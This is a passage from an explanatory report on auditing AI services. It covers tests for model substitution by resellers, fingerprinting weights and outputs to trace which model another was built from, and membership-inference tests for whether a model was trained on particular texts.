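The biggest weakness is again that a change in settings can make the right model fail. Miao and colleagues kept the same model but changed its instructions or sampling settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, but DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate ones, such as a request for lowercase answers. A failed audit is therefore good evidence that the reseller's service behaves differently from the official one, but not that the reseller has changed the model.

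### What the audit of resellers found

*Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 unofficial resellers through a search of code published with conference papers, and 187 papers had used them. A deliberate audit of 24 endpoints at three of these resellers then found evidence of substitution, after many researchers had already used the services for their experiments.

The auditors used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the closest match among the models in its database. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a separate trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate of false alarms, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one on average. The test of Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest cases and missed 18.7% of substitutions. But the LLMmap trial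 included only three kinds of substitution, which is not many for estimating error rates in a market full of unknown models.

The 11 mismatches also vary in how strongly they suggest fraud. Four pointed to a newer or larger model that normally costs more than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest reseller would have little reason to make that switch, so an error in the test or in the reseller's routing seems more likely. Two endpoints advertising GPT-5 were matched to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, but the match was poor, since both were further from it than any official model was from its own entry in the database. Like the method trained only on ginkgo and echinacea, LLMmap has to choose from its list, so these endpoints may have been running something else. The strongest cases are probably the two where a request for DeepSeek-Reasoner seemed to get DeepSeek-Chat,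 the version that does not reason before answering. These resellers also did worse on difficult mathematics.

A reseller's model can also match the fingerprint of the advertised model but perform much worse. LLMmap identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini-2.5-flash, but on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the resellers scored about 37% while the official service scored 83.8%. The resellers might have been using different settings or buying access from the same faulty supplier, but according to the paper, performance alone cannot establish the cause.

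### When the developer changes its own service

If the developer itself changes a closed model, customers have no official copy of the original to compare it with. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the service's answers over time. A customer who saved a set of answers before the change can collect more afterward and run the same two-sample test. This can show that something changed after the first set was collected, but not whether the first set came from the advertised model.

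Regular checks also need a strict threshold. A customer who runs a weekly test with a 5% false positive rate has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At a 0.1% rate, the chance falls to about 5%, but the test needs more answers from the model to detect a change of the same size.

So far, users have often noticed changes first. In May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI then said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and it began to publish the prompts. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

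Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 were harder to recognise because the answers were worse without being so obviously strange. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), says that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and became more common from 29 August. A second affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in all, and reports that in the worst hour Anthropic sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.

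Anthropic had better access to the model than any customer, but its own evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported. Willison quotes the company's explanation in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the faults. Anthropic also says that it never deliberately lowers quality to cope with demand. Comparing new answers with old ones could not confirm this, because a bug and a deliberate cut in quality can change the text in the same way.

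InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, came from three unrelated changes Anthropic made to the product in March and April 2026. One changed how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't seem to fit together. None of the changes affected the weights or the API, so an auditor who tested the API during those six weeks should have found nothing wrong, even though customers were right that Claude Code had become worse.

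## Can weights or outputs show which model another was built from?

Tests for substitution can't show whether the advertised model was itself built from someone else's. Fine-tuning a published model costs far less than training one from scratch, so a company that wants to look like a serious developer may be tempted to start from a rival's weights without saying so. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lets developers name a base model but doesn't check whether they named the right one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site.

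### Why separately trained models don't match

Weights start out random, and two training runs that start from different weights end with different weights, even if the models perform equally well. One reason is that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. A unit that responds to French words might be number 12 in one model and number 3,050 in another, so a tester who compares the models position by position is comparing the weights of unrelated units.

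Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights instead of random ones. It usually changes each weight only slightly, so the two models' weights still match closely, position by position.

A tester can measure the match with cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.0014 for half a million numbers. If fine-tuning adds a change 5% as long as the original arrow and at right angles to it, the cosine between parent and child is 1/√(1 + 0.05²) = 0.9988.

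Real models behave much like this. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a 4-bit copy of it, but 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

### Signals that survive bigger changes

Comparing weights directly doesn't work when they no longer line up. A developer might remove layers or units to shrink the model. They might also reorder the units and adjust the next layer to match, which doesn't change the model's answers. Researchers have therefore looked for features that don't depend on the weights' positions.

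One possible fingerprint is the spread of the weights in each layer. A language model usually has a few dozen layers, and each contains four matrices (tables of weights) for attention, the mechanism that lets the model use earlier words when it predicts the next one. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation of each attention matrix and plot it against depth. This gives four curves per model, which they rescale and correlate with another model's curves. Reordering a matrix's weights doesn't change their standard deviation, and the curves remain recognisable after fine-tuning. But a model with 32 layers has only 128 of these values, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar ones, so two models' curves can match by coincidence far more easily than half a million weights can. Yoon and colleagues do not guarantee the method for models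 with fewer than a billion weights.

Another approach uses singular values. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Geometrically, it stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. They stay the same if someone reorders or rotates the directions. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) first multiply pairs of attention matrices, so that doubling one and halving the other makes no difference. They then compare only the largest singular values, because earlier research had found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones.

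The table shows how the two kinds of comparison performed on models related to Llama-2-7B, a Meta base model. The singular-value score cannot go above 0.976.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Direct weight similarity | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, a fine-tuned chatbot | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llemma, after long further training on mathematics | 0.505 | 0.953 |
| A merge with another model | 0.999 | 0.976 |
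| Half the weights removed, then retrained | 0.906 | 0.973 |
| Sheared-Llama, cut down to 2.7 billion weights | 0.000 | 0.905 |
| Camelidae, expanded to a larger architecture | 0.020 | 0.976 |
| The same model with its units reordered | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| OPT-6.7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.503 |

Comparing singular values detects several related models that direct comparison misses, but it also gives an unrelated model a score of 0.503. A high direct similarity is therefore stronger evidence of descent than a high singular-value score, but a low direct similarity is only weak evidence against descent if the developer has changed the model's shape.

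Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found a trace that exists before training begins. When they fed random text to untrained models, the models predicted some tokens far more often than others. In a model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single token was the top prediction for up to 10.2% of the inputs. Changing the random starting weights changed which token was predicted most often.

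Training hides most of this preference but does not remove it completely. To compare two trained models, Li and colleagues give both the same random inputs and pick out the internal features that are unusually strong in both. They then check whether those features rise and fall together more than random noise would. In an experiment with four small models, each trained model matched its own starting weights. None of the mismatched pairs they tested passed, although all four models had learned from the same texts in the same order. Like the isotope ratio of vanillin made from glucose, this trace comes from the starting material. The method also recognised descendants of Llama-2-7B, which are much larger than the four models in the experiment, including one trained on a further 1.8 billion tokens.

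### How often do weight tests make mistakes?

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, combines four signals: a sample of the weights, the spread of weights in each layer, singular values, and the short lists of numbers that layers use to rescale and shift their signals. It always samples the same positions, so it can read only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model with seven billion weights. The tool converts the evidence into a probability, identifies a parent only at 0.90 or above, and labels results from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive but inconclusive.

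In July 2026 Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose parents the publishers had documented, with eight candidate parents. They scored 13 of the 15, and the tool ranked the true parent first for all 13, with a probability of at least 0.943. In 107 comparisons between models from different families, which they call hard negatives, the highest probability was 0.660, so there were no false positives.

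This is a good result from a small benchmark. If the true false positive rate were 2.8%, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing no false positives in 107 independent comparisons. The tool's database contains 37 base models, so at that rate a scan of one new model would produce about one false match on average. The real rate may be much lower, but showing that would take thousands of comparisons.

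The benchmark also left out some difficult cases. Bin Adil and Aamir excluded wrong parents from the right family, such as a later version of Mistral, because those models are related. They had also decided beforehand not to score two of the 15 models. One was SOLAR, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the tool found no match for it. A company that wanted to hide a model's origin might well release something like SOLAR.

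Cisco, the networking company, offers a similar tool, the Model Provenance Kit. Its developers tested it on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones, and it misclassified four pairs. The errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. When judging whether two models are related, the kit ignores similarities between their tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Counting them would produce false positives, because separately trained models such as StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer. The kit correctly treated OpenLLaMA, an independent copy of Llama's design, as unrelated to Llama 2.

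Neither tool can be expected to detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another's answers without inheriting its weights.

### Working out the proportions of a merge

Hobbyists and companies often merge models by averaging their weights. If a share f of the merged model comes from model B and the rest from model A, every weight follows the same mixing equation as the δ13C of blended vanillin. The chemist has only one such equation and usually doesn't know the natural vanillin's exact δ13C. Someone investigating a merge can download the exact weights of A and B, and has about half a million equations with the same unknown f.

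Suppose two of A's weights are 0.50 and 0.20, the matching weights in B are 0.54 and 0.18, and those in the merged model are 0.512 and 0.194. The first weight has moved 0.012 of the 0.040 from A to B, and the second has moved 0.006 of the 0.020. Both give f = 30%. Real merging methods leave small discrepancies, so the equations don't agree exactly. Bin Adil and Aamir use least squares, which finds the proportions that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

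Fitting the proportions of a merge directly to the weights fails because the parents are usually fine-tuned from the same base and have almost identical weights, so many different proportions fit about equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir require the proportions to add up to one, which lets them subtract a shared base or one of the parents from the other models' weights. This leaves mostly the changes made by each fine-tuning, which the method can separate because they tend to point in very different directions.

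They checked the method on merges whose creators had published the recipe. Monarch-7B combines three models in published proportions of 36, 34 and 30%, which the method estimated as 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1%. In NeuralPipe-7B, the proportions of the two parents vary from layer to layer. For its attention matrices, the method's estimates differed from the published proportions by at most 4.8 percentage points.

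The method is less reliable at detecting whether a merge took place. A model fine-tuned from the same base as the candidates can by chance look slightly like a mixture of them, so the tool calls a model a merge only if the mixture explains at least 30% of what the best single parent leaves unexplained. Monarch reached only 21.9%, so the tool labelled it ambiguous even though it estimated the proportions almost exactly.

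The investigator also has to include the right models in the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch is a fine-tuned version of Monarch, and the method correctly gave Monarch 100% when it was on the list. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the method gave one of them 44%. Chemists have the same problem if they overlook a possible source. But two different vanillin blends can easily have the same δ13C, while two different merges are very unlikely to match on half a million weights.

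A model's outputs contain much less information about proportions. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, merged two image generators so that the second supplied 25, 50 or 75% of the weights. On a scale from the first parent (0%) to the second (100%), the merged models' pictures came out at 14, 29 and 47%, in the right order but well below the true proportions. The method correctly traced lightly modified generators and merges to a base model in 551 of 576 sets of images. It succeeded in only one of 360 sets from generators that developers had heavily retrained to produce a distinct style, such as anime.

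### Looking for a parent in the answers

When a company keeps its model behind an API, outsiders have to look for its parent through its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this by comparing single words:

1. The tester picks thousands of short random prompts, avoiding ones with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
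2. The suspect, the possible parents and a set of unrelated control models each supply the next token.
3. The tester calculates how often each of the other models agrees with the suspect.
4. If a possible parent agrees most often, the tester checks whether its lead over every other model is too large to be chance.

The control models are the reference set. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 43% of the prompts and with the closest control on 40%. A lead that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time with 1,000 prompts but less than 1% of the time with 3,000, so with 3,000 the tester can be fairly confident that the lead is real.

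Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with four billion weights or fewer. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the parents it named were correct (its precision), and it found the parents of 80 to 90% of the derived models (its recall). In the larger of the two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derived from another. Precision would probably be lower in a collection where hidden parents are rare.

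Using more prompts increased recall but lowered precision, because a more sensitive test also detects the above-average agreement between models that learned from similar texts. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. If all the controls are general-purpose models, any two coding models will look related.

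Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, show that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its child. Their test avoids this problem by using the order of the training texts, which developers normally shuffle. A model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to texts it saw late in training than to earlier ones, and its fine-tuned descendants inherit this pattern. The parent's developer can therefore check whether a suspect model also tends to give higher probabilities to the texts that came later in the parent's training. An unrelated model may have learned from the same texts, but its probabilities can match the parent's shuffled order only by chance.

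The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but testing many texts can make it detectable. With a million passages, the standard error is about 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data. In all but six cases, the chance of such a strong result from an unrelated model was at most one in 100 million.

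They also found that pythia-2.8b-deduped was mislabeled. It was documented as trained on data with duplicates removed, but its probabilities followed the order of the data in the version that still contained them.

The test's main drawback is that it needs the ordered training data, which most developers keep secret. A developer can still run the test privately. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers release the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

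*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model was built from another by looking for shared mistakes. Scholars compare old manuscripts in the same way, because if two copies contain the same odd error, one was probably copied from the other or both were copied from the same source. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Stemma selects 40 that the possible parent answers wrongly. The parent must confidently choose the same wrong option even when the options are reordered, and the mistake must be uncommon in an unrelated model. In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for ten.

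Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related ones. At those rates, a website that checked 10,000 pairs, 100 of them related, would correctly flag about 88 pairs and wrongly flag about 99.

When Zhang and colleagues ran the test from Nikolić and colleagues on the same 770 pairs, it scored 0.556, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing (a perfect ranking scores 1). This was apparently because they had prompted many of the parents in plain text but the suspects in a chat format. When they used plain text for every model, the score rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Outsiders may not be able to make that correction, because a company's API can add the chat format automatically.

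Stemma and the test of Nikolić and colleagues both assume that the suspect's developer isn't trying to evade them. A developer who knew which questions to expect could change the model's answers, and researchers have already defeated fingerprints that others thought were robust. Combining several signals makes evasion harder. For example, it is suspicious if a model's singular values match a parent's but its individual weights don't. Enough retraining would probably erase most of these signals, but there is little point if it costs nearly as much as training a model from scratch, just as there is little point in forging vanillin if the forgery costs nearly as much as natural vanillin.

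### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known dispute over a model's parent began in July 2025, when Yoon and colleagues published their method and accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, which it presented as its own work, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A developer can make such a model by copying parts of an ordinary model several times and training the copies further.

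The curves for the two models had an average correlation of 0.927, while for most other pairs among the 12 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, it was between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' curves for weights outside the attention matrices were also very similar. As a check, Yoon and colleagues examined a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly made from an older Qwen model, and it too had kept the older model's pattern.

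Huawei denied the accusation. The group's analysis then disappeared from the website where the group had posted it, and Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 0.927. Correlations between models within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so the gap between Pangu and the nearest comparison is much smaller than the usual background suggests. Li and colleagues also tested the method on small models with known histories and found two serious errors. It gave 0.950, higher than Pangu's score, to a model that had started from different random weights, and only 0.489 to a true descendant that had been further trained on computer code. Yoon and colleagues do not vouch for the method on models this small, so such errors may be less common in large ones. But the first error shows that a similar training recipe can produce similar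 curves without any copying.

The correlation is high enough to justify a closer look, but on its own it doesn't prove that Huawei copied Qwen. Comparing the attention weights directly could be more convincing. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, which would have weakened any match, but Llemma kept a similarity of about 0.5 with Llama 2 after long further training, while unrelated models score close to zero.

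### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The clue to its origin was an exposed model name, not a statistical test. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports that the origin came out after Kimi employees examined the model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then admitted it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start.

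Cursor had a commercial licence through another company, Fireworks, so the problem was disclosure, not theft. A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and that Cursor had done the rest. Merge decomposition could not recover that proportion. If Cursor started from Kimi's weights and trained them further, then all of Composer 2's original weights came from Kimi, and the quarter is the share of training done before Cursor took over. A lineage test might detect the parent, but it would have great difficulty estimating that share.

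### Nemotron's mixed ancestry

A match with another model also leaves out much of how a developer built the new one. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, a joint study by Cisco and the AI company VAIL, distinguish six kinds of information about a model's supply chain:

- who developed and released it
- which earlier weights it descends from
- where its training data came from
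- which other models generated or graded that data
- who hosts it and can update it
- how it behaves

Chang and colleagues studied Nemotron, a family of models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some Nemotron models descend from Qwen, some from Llama, and some from NVIDIA's own base models. The researchers looked up each model's nearest neighbours in two catalogues and counted how many of those neighbours were Qwen models. Cisco's catalogue compares weights, and VAIL's compares the scores that models assign to possible next tokens.

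| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts, so traces of Qwen remain detectable after NVIDIA's further training. NVIDIA's own base models are no closer to Qwen in weights than the catalogue average, but they seem to be somewhat closer in behaviour. NVIDIA has said it uses Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference. Chang and colleagues point out that the difference could also come from the makeup of the two catalogues or from chance.

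Individual models also differed widely from the averages. The Qwen share measured from behaviour ranged from 0 to 54% for Nemotron models that descend from Qwen, and from 1 to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's own base models. A new Nemotron model with a Qwen share of 25% could belong to either group, so an auditor would need to compare its weights directly with Qwen's or ask NVIDIA for its training records.

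## Can a model reveal what data it was trained on?

NVIDIA's training records could show how much of Nemotron derives from Qwen, but most developers keep such records secret. Authors and publishers who suspect that a company trained a model on their work therefore look for evidence in the model itself. This is harder than finding a parent model, because one article among billions changes the weights only slightly.

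Computer scientists call this kind of test membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could leak whether a particular record was in their training data. One of the datasets used in the study contained hospital discharge records, so confirming that someone's record was included could alone reveal that they had been a patient.

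### Comparing a model with itself

A model usually predicts a text a little better if that text was in its training data. Testers measure the model's prediction errors with the loss, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes the simplest test, which labels a text as training data if its loss is below a threshold.

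A test that flags text to which a model assigns high probability mostly picks out predictable text. Suppose a model assigns the tokens of a standard software licence a typical probability of 60%, whether or not it was trained on the licence. It assigns those of an unusual poem 5% without training on the poem and 6% with it. The test flags the licence but not the poem, although training changed only the poem's probabilities. The tester needs to know what probabilities the model would have assigned to the same text without training on it.

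One way to estimate this is to train other models, called reference models:

1. The tester collects a large pool of texts and trains many models, each on a random half of the pool.
2. For any given text, about half of these models had it in their training data. The tester records every model's loss on it.
3. This gives two groups of losses, one with the text and one without.
4. The tester measures the suspect model's loss and calculates which group it fits better.

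For example, suppose the loss on a text averages 2.95 for models trained on it and 3.00 for models that weren't, and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05. A loss of 2.93 is then about 2.5 times as likely if the suspect model was trained on the text as if it wasn't, which is only weak evidence that it was.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and one billion weights, to test membership inference attacks. They used 128 reference models for each attack. They scored the attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data (0.5 for guessing).

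When each model made one pass through a normal amount of data, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were in the training data, while guessing would have found about 500. Detection was easier when texts were repeated, with the AUC for one model rising from 0.57 to 0.80 after ten passes over the same texts. An outsider would probably do worse, since nobody will train 128 copies of a leading commercial model to settle a dispute.

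### Tests that recognised dates

Tests that use no reference models need less computation, and they once seemed to work much better. Researchers often evaluated them on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which many models were trained on, and articles from after the start of 2023, which those models could not have been trained on. The best published test identified 43.2% of the older articles as training data, with a false positive rate of 5%.

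Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, outperformed the best published results on all eight collections they examined without using the AI model being tested. On a collection of articles, flagging those whose latest date was before 2023 caught 52.3% of the training articles. A simple program that learned which words were typical of training and non-training articles caught 94.7%.

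Even a small difference in date can matter. In one collection of scientific papers, those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February 2023 to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

When the articles a model trained on are older than the ones it didn't, a test that beats guessing may have detected only the date. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) checked this by replacing the older Wikipedia articles with others from the same period that the developers had deliberately kept out of the training data. A leading test still separated these from the recent articles with an AUC of 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing, even though the model had trained on neither set.

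Fairer comparisons give much weaker results. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that a partly trained model had already processed with texts that came later in its shuffled training data. None of six tests did significantly better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. With a 1% false positive rate, the tests identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of the training texts, when guessing would identify 1%.

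*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 tests on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The study matched the two groups of texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, but results varied widely between kinds of text. The more effective tests averaged 0.90 on one set of worked solutions to school maths problems and 0.50 on academic papers. When the groups were not matched, the AUC of individual tests changed by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. A bad comparison can therefore cause a test to miss real training data as well as produce false alarms.

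### The missing comparison

Researchers can build a fair comparison when they know what is in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that someone accusing a company cannot do this if the company keeps its training data secret. A false positive rate of 1% should mean that if the company retrained its model many times without the disputed text, the test would wrongly flag the text in 1% of those models. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the training method, and could not afford to repeat the training. The false positive rate is therefore unknown, and the company can always say that its model just happens to predict this text well.

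The obvious substitutes all have problems. Texts published after the company stopped collecting data differ in date from the texts being tested. A tester can reduce this difference by using only texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but then the test covers only a few weeks of publications. It may also find nothing, because the company could have copied the website a year earlier, before any of these texts appeared.

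An author could instead compare a published work with unpublished drafts. But the final version is usually more polished, so it may be easier for a model to predict. Publication also changes the rest of the internet. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. If a company then trained a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages, with every excerpt from the books removed, the model would still predict the books' text better with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because so many of those pages mention Harry Potter.

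This is a strong argument against treating a membership score as proof. It is weaker when a developer publishes its data and methods, or when a court can force the developer to cooperate, because someone could then train a comparison model. Even a good comparison, though, doesn't solve the whole problem.

### One document with a nearly perfect comparison

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on known documents with a version trained without them, which outsiders lack. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and the order in which the model processed it. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include. They then repeated the last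 50 billion tokens of the model's training, with the chosen documents replacing small parts of the original data. The institute's own model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from those replacements, so its predictions showed how well the retrained model would have predicted each document without training on it.

For 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, training once on one document from each pair made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, relative to the other document. The document used in training gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. But when the researchers judged documents one at a time, using a single threshold with a 1% false positive rate, they identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training.

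Inclusion is difficult to detect because the probabilities of documents outside the training data also changed, and by different amounts. Scientific papers that the researchers had left out became about 4% more probable per token, probably because the model had trained on many other papers. That is more than the 2% a paper gained from its own inclusion.

A better statistic that accounts for the noise in each document's score raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document also helped. The original statistic then detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but still only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition made more difference. The original statistic detected about 14% of papers that the researchers included twice, 41% of those included four times and 79% of those included eight times. These last three figures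 are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs.

All of these results come from one fairly small model. Shi and colleagues found that tests that need less computation worked somewhat better as models grew to 13 billion weights but hardly improved after that, so single documents probably won't become easy to detect in larger models.

### Twenty right and 99 wrong

Even a much better test can be wrong about most of the works it flags when few of the candidates were in the training data, just as a test for rare fraud can. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 works, of which the developer used 100. A test that catches 20% of the used works and has a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 20 works and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. Only about one in six of the flagged works would have been in the training data, and the test would miss 80 of the works the developer used.

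The table repeats this calculation with the detection rates from Banaei and colleagues:

| Test | Used works flagged (of 100) | Unused works flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| Original statistic, 1% false positives | 4 | 99 | 4% |
| Better statistic, 1% false positives | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Better statistic, 0.1% false positives | 3 | 10 | 23% |
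| Original statistic, papers included eight times | 79 | 99 | 44% |

An auditor who only wants to know how many works the developer used, not which ones, could subtract the expected false positives from the total. Subtracting about 100 from 119 flags leaves an excess of 19, which at these rates corresponds to 100 used works. But the auditor would need to know the false positive rate very precisely. If the true rate were 1.2%, the test would flag 120 works even if the developer had used none of the 10,000. The argument of Zhang and colleagues matters most here, because nobody outside the company can measure the rate that precisely.

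### Testing a whole collection

An author or newspaper usually has many texts, and Maini and colleagues propose testing them together, a method they call dataset inference. The author supplies published texts and unpublished ones of the same kind, and the tester splits each group in half. A program uses the first halves to learn which combination of membership tests best separates published from unpublished texts. The tester uses that combination to score the second halves and checks whether the two groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

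Pooling scores reduces the random error, as it does in audits of AI services, so scores that could rarely identify one document could still identify a small collection. In the experiment of Banaei and colleagues, the average gain from including a document was 0.71 times the standard deviation of that gain across pairs. Averaging over 13 pairs makes the random error √13 ≈ 3.6 times smaller. The average gain is then about 2.6 times the random error, which is enough to pass a 5% threshold about 80% of the time.

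The figure of 13 pairs applies to an almost perfect comparison model. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs when they used a model trained on the same data in a different order. They needed 87 with the version of the model that the institute had published before the last stage of training, which is the easiest for an outsider to obtain. Maini and colleagues did not use a closely matched comparison model and needed about 1,000 passages. At a threshold of 0.1, their method recognised every part of the training data they tested and produced no false positives.

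If the groups differ consistently for reasons unrelated to training, pooling results across many texts makes the test more certain of the wrong answer. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with a set of StackExchange posts. Neither the papers nor the posts were in the model's training data, but more than 99.9% of the time the test wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the papers.

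*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences in topic and wording between a single author's blog posts led to many false positives. The paper suggests having a language model write the comparison texts in the style of the originals. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried that method on collections the size of a typical AI exam. The method gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases, mostly because it failed to recognise real training data. The machine-written text was too easy to tell from the real text. This problem nearly disappeared for one large set of web pages, but few authors have written that much.

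Most of these tests also need the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text, and many companies don't reveal these probabilities. Maini and colleagues expect a court or another neutral party to obtain them. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's answers, but its method can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

### When a model repeats the text

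A model sometimes continues a text from its training data word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words.

This avoids the problem of the missing comparison because a long match is very unlikely to happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts the tester tried, divided by the number of equally plausible continuations. If each token could plausibly have been either of two, fifty tokens have 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, or about a thousand trillion. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would then have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match. Seven tokens,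 or about five words, have only 128 possible continuations, so the same tester could easily find a match that short by chance.

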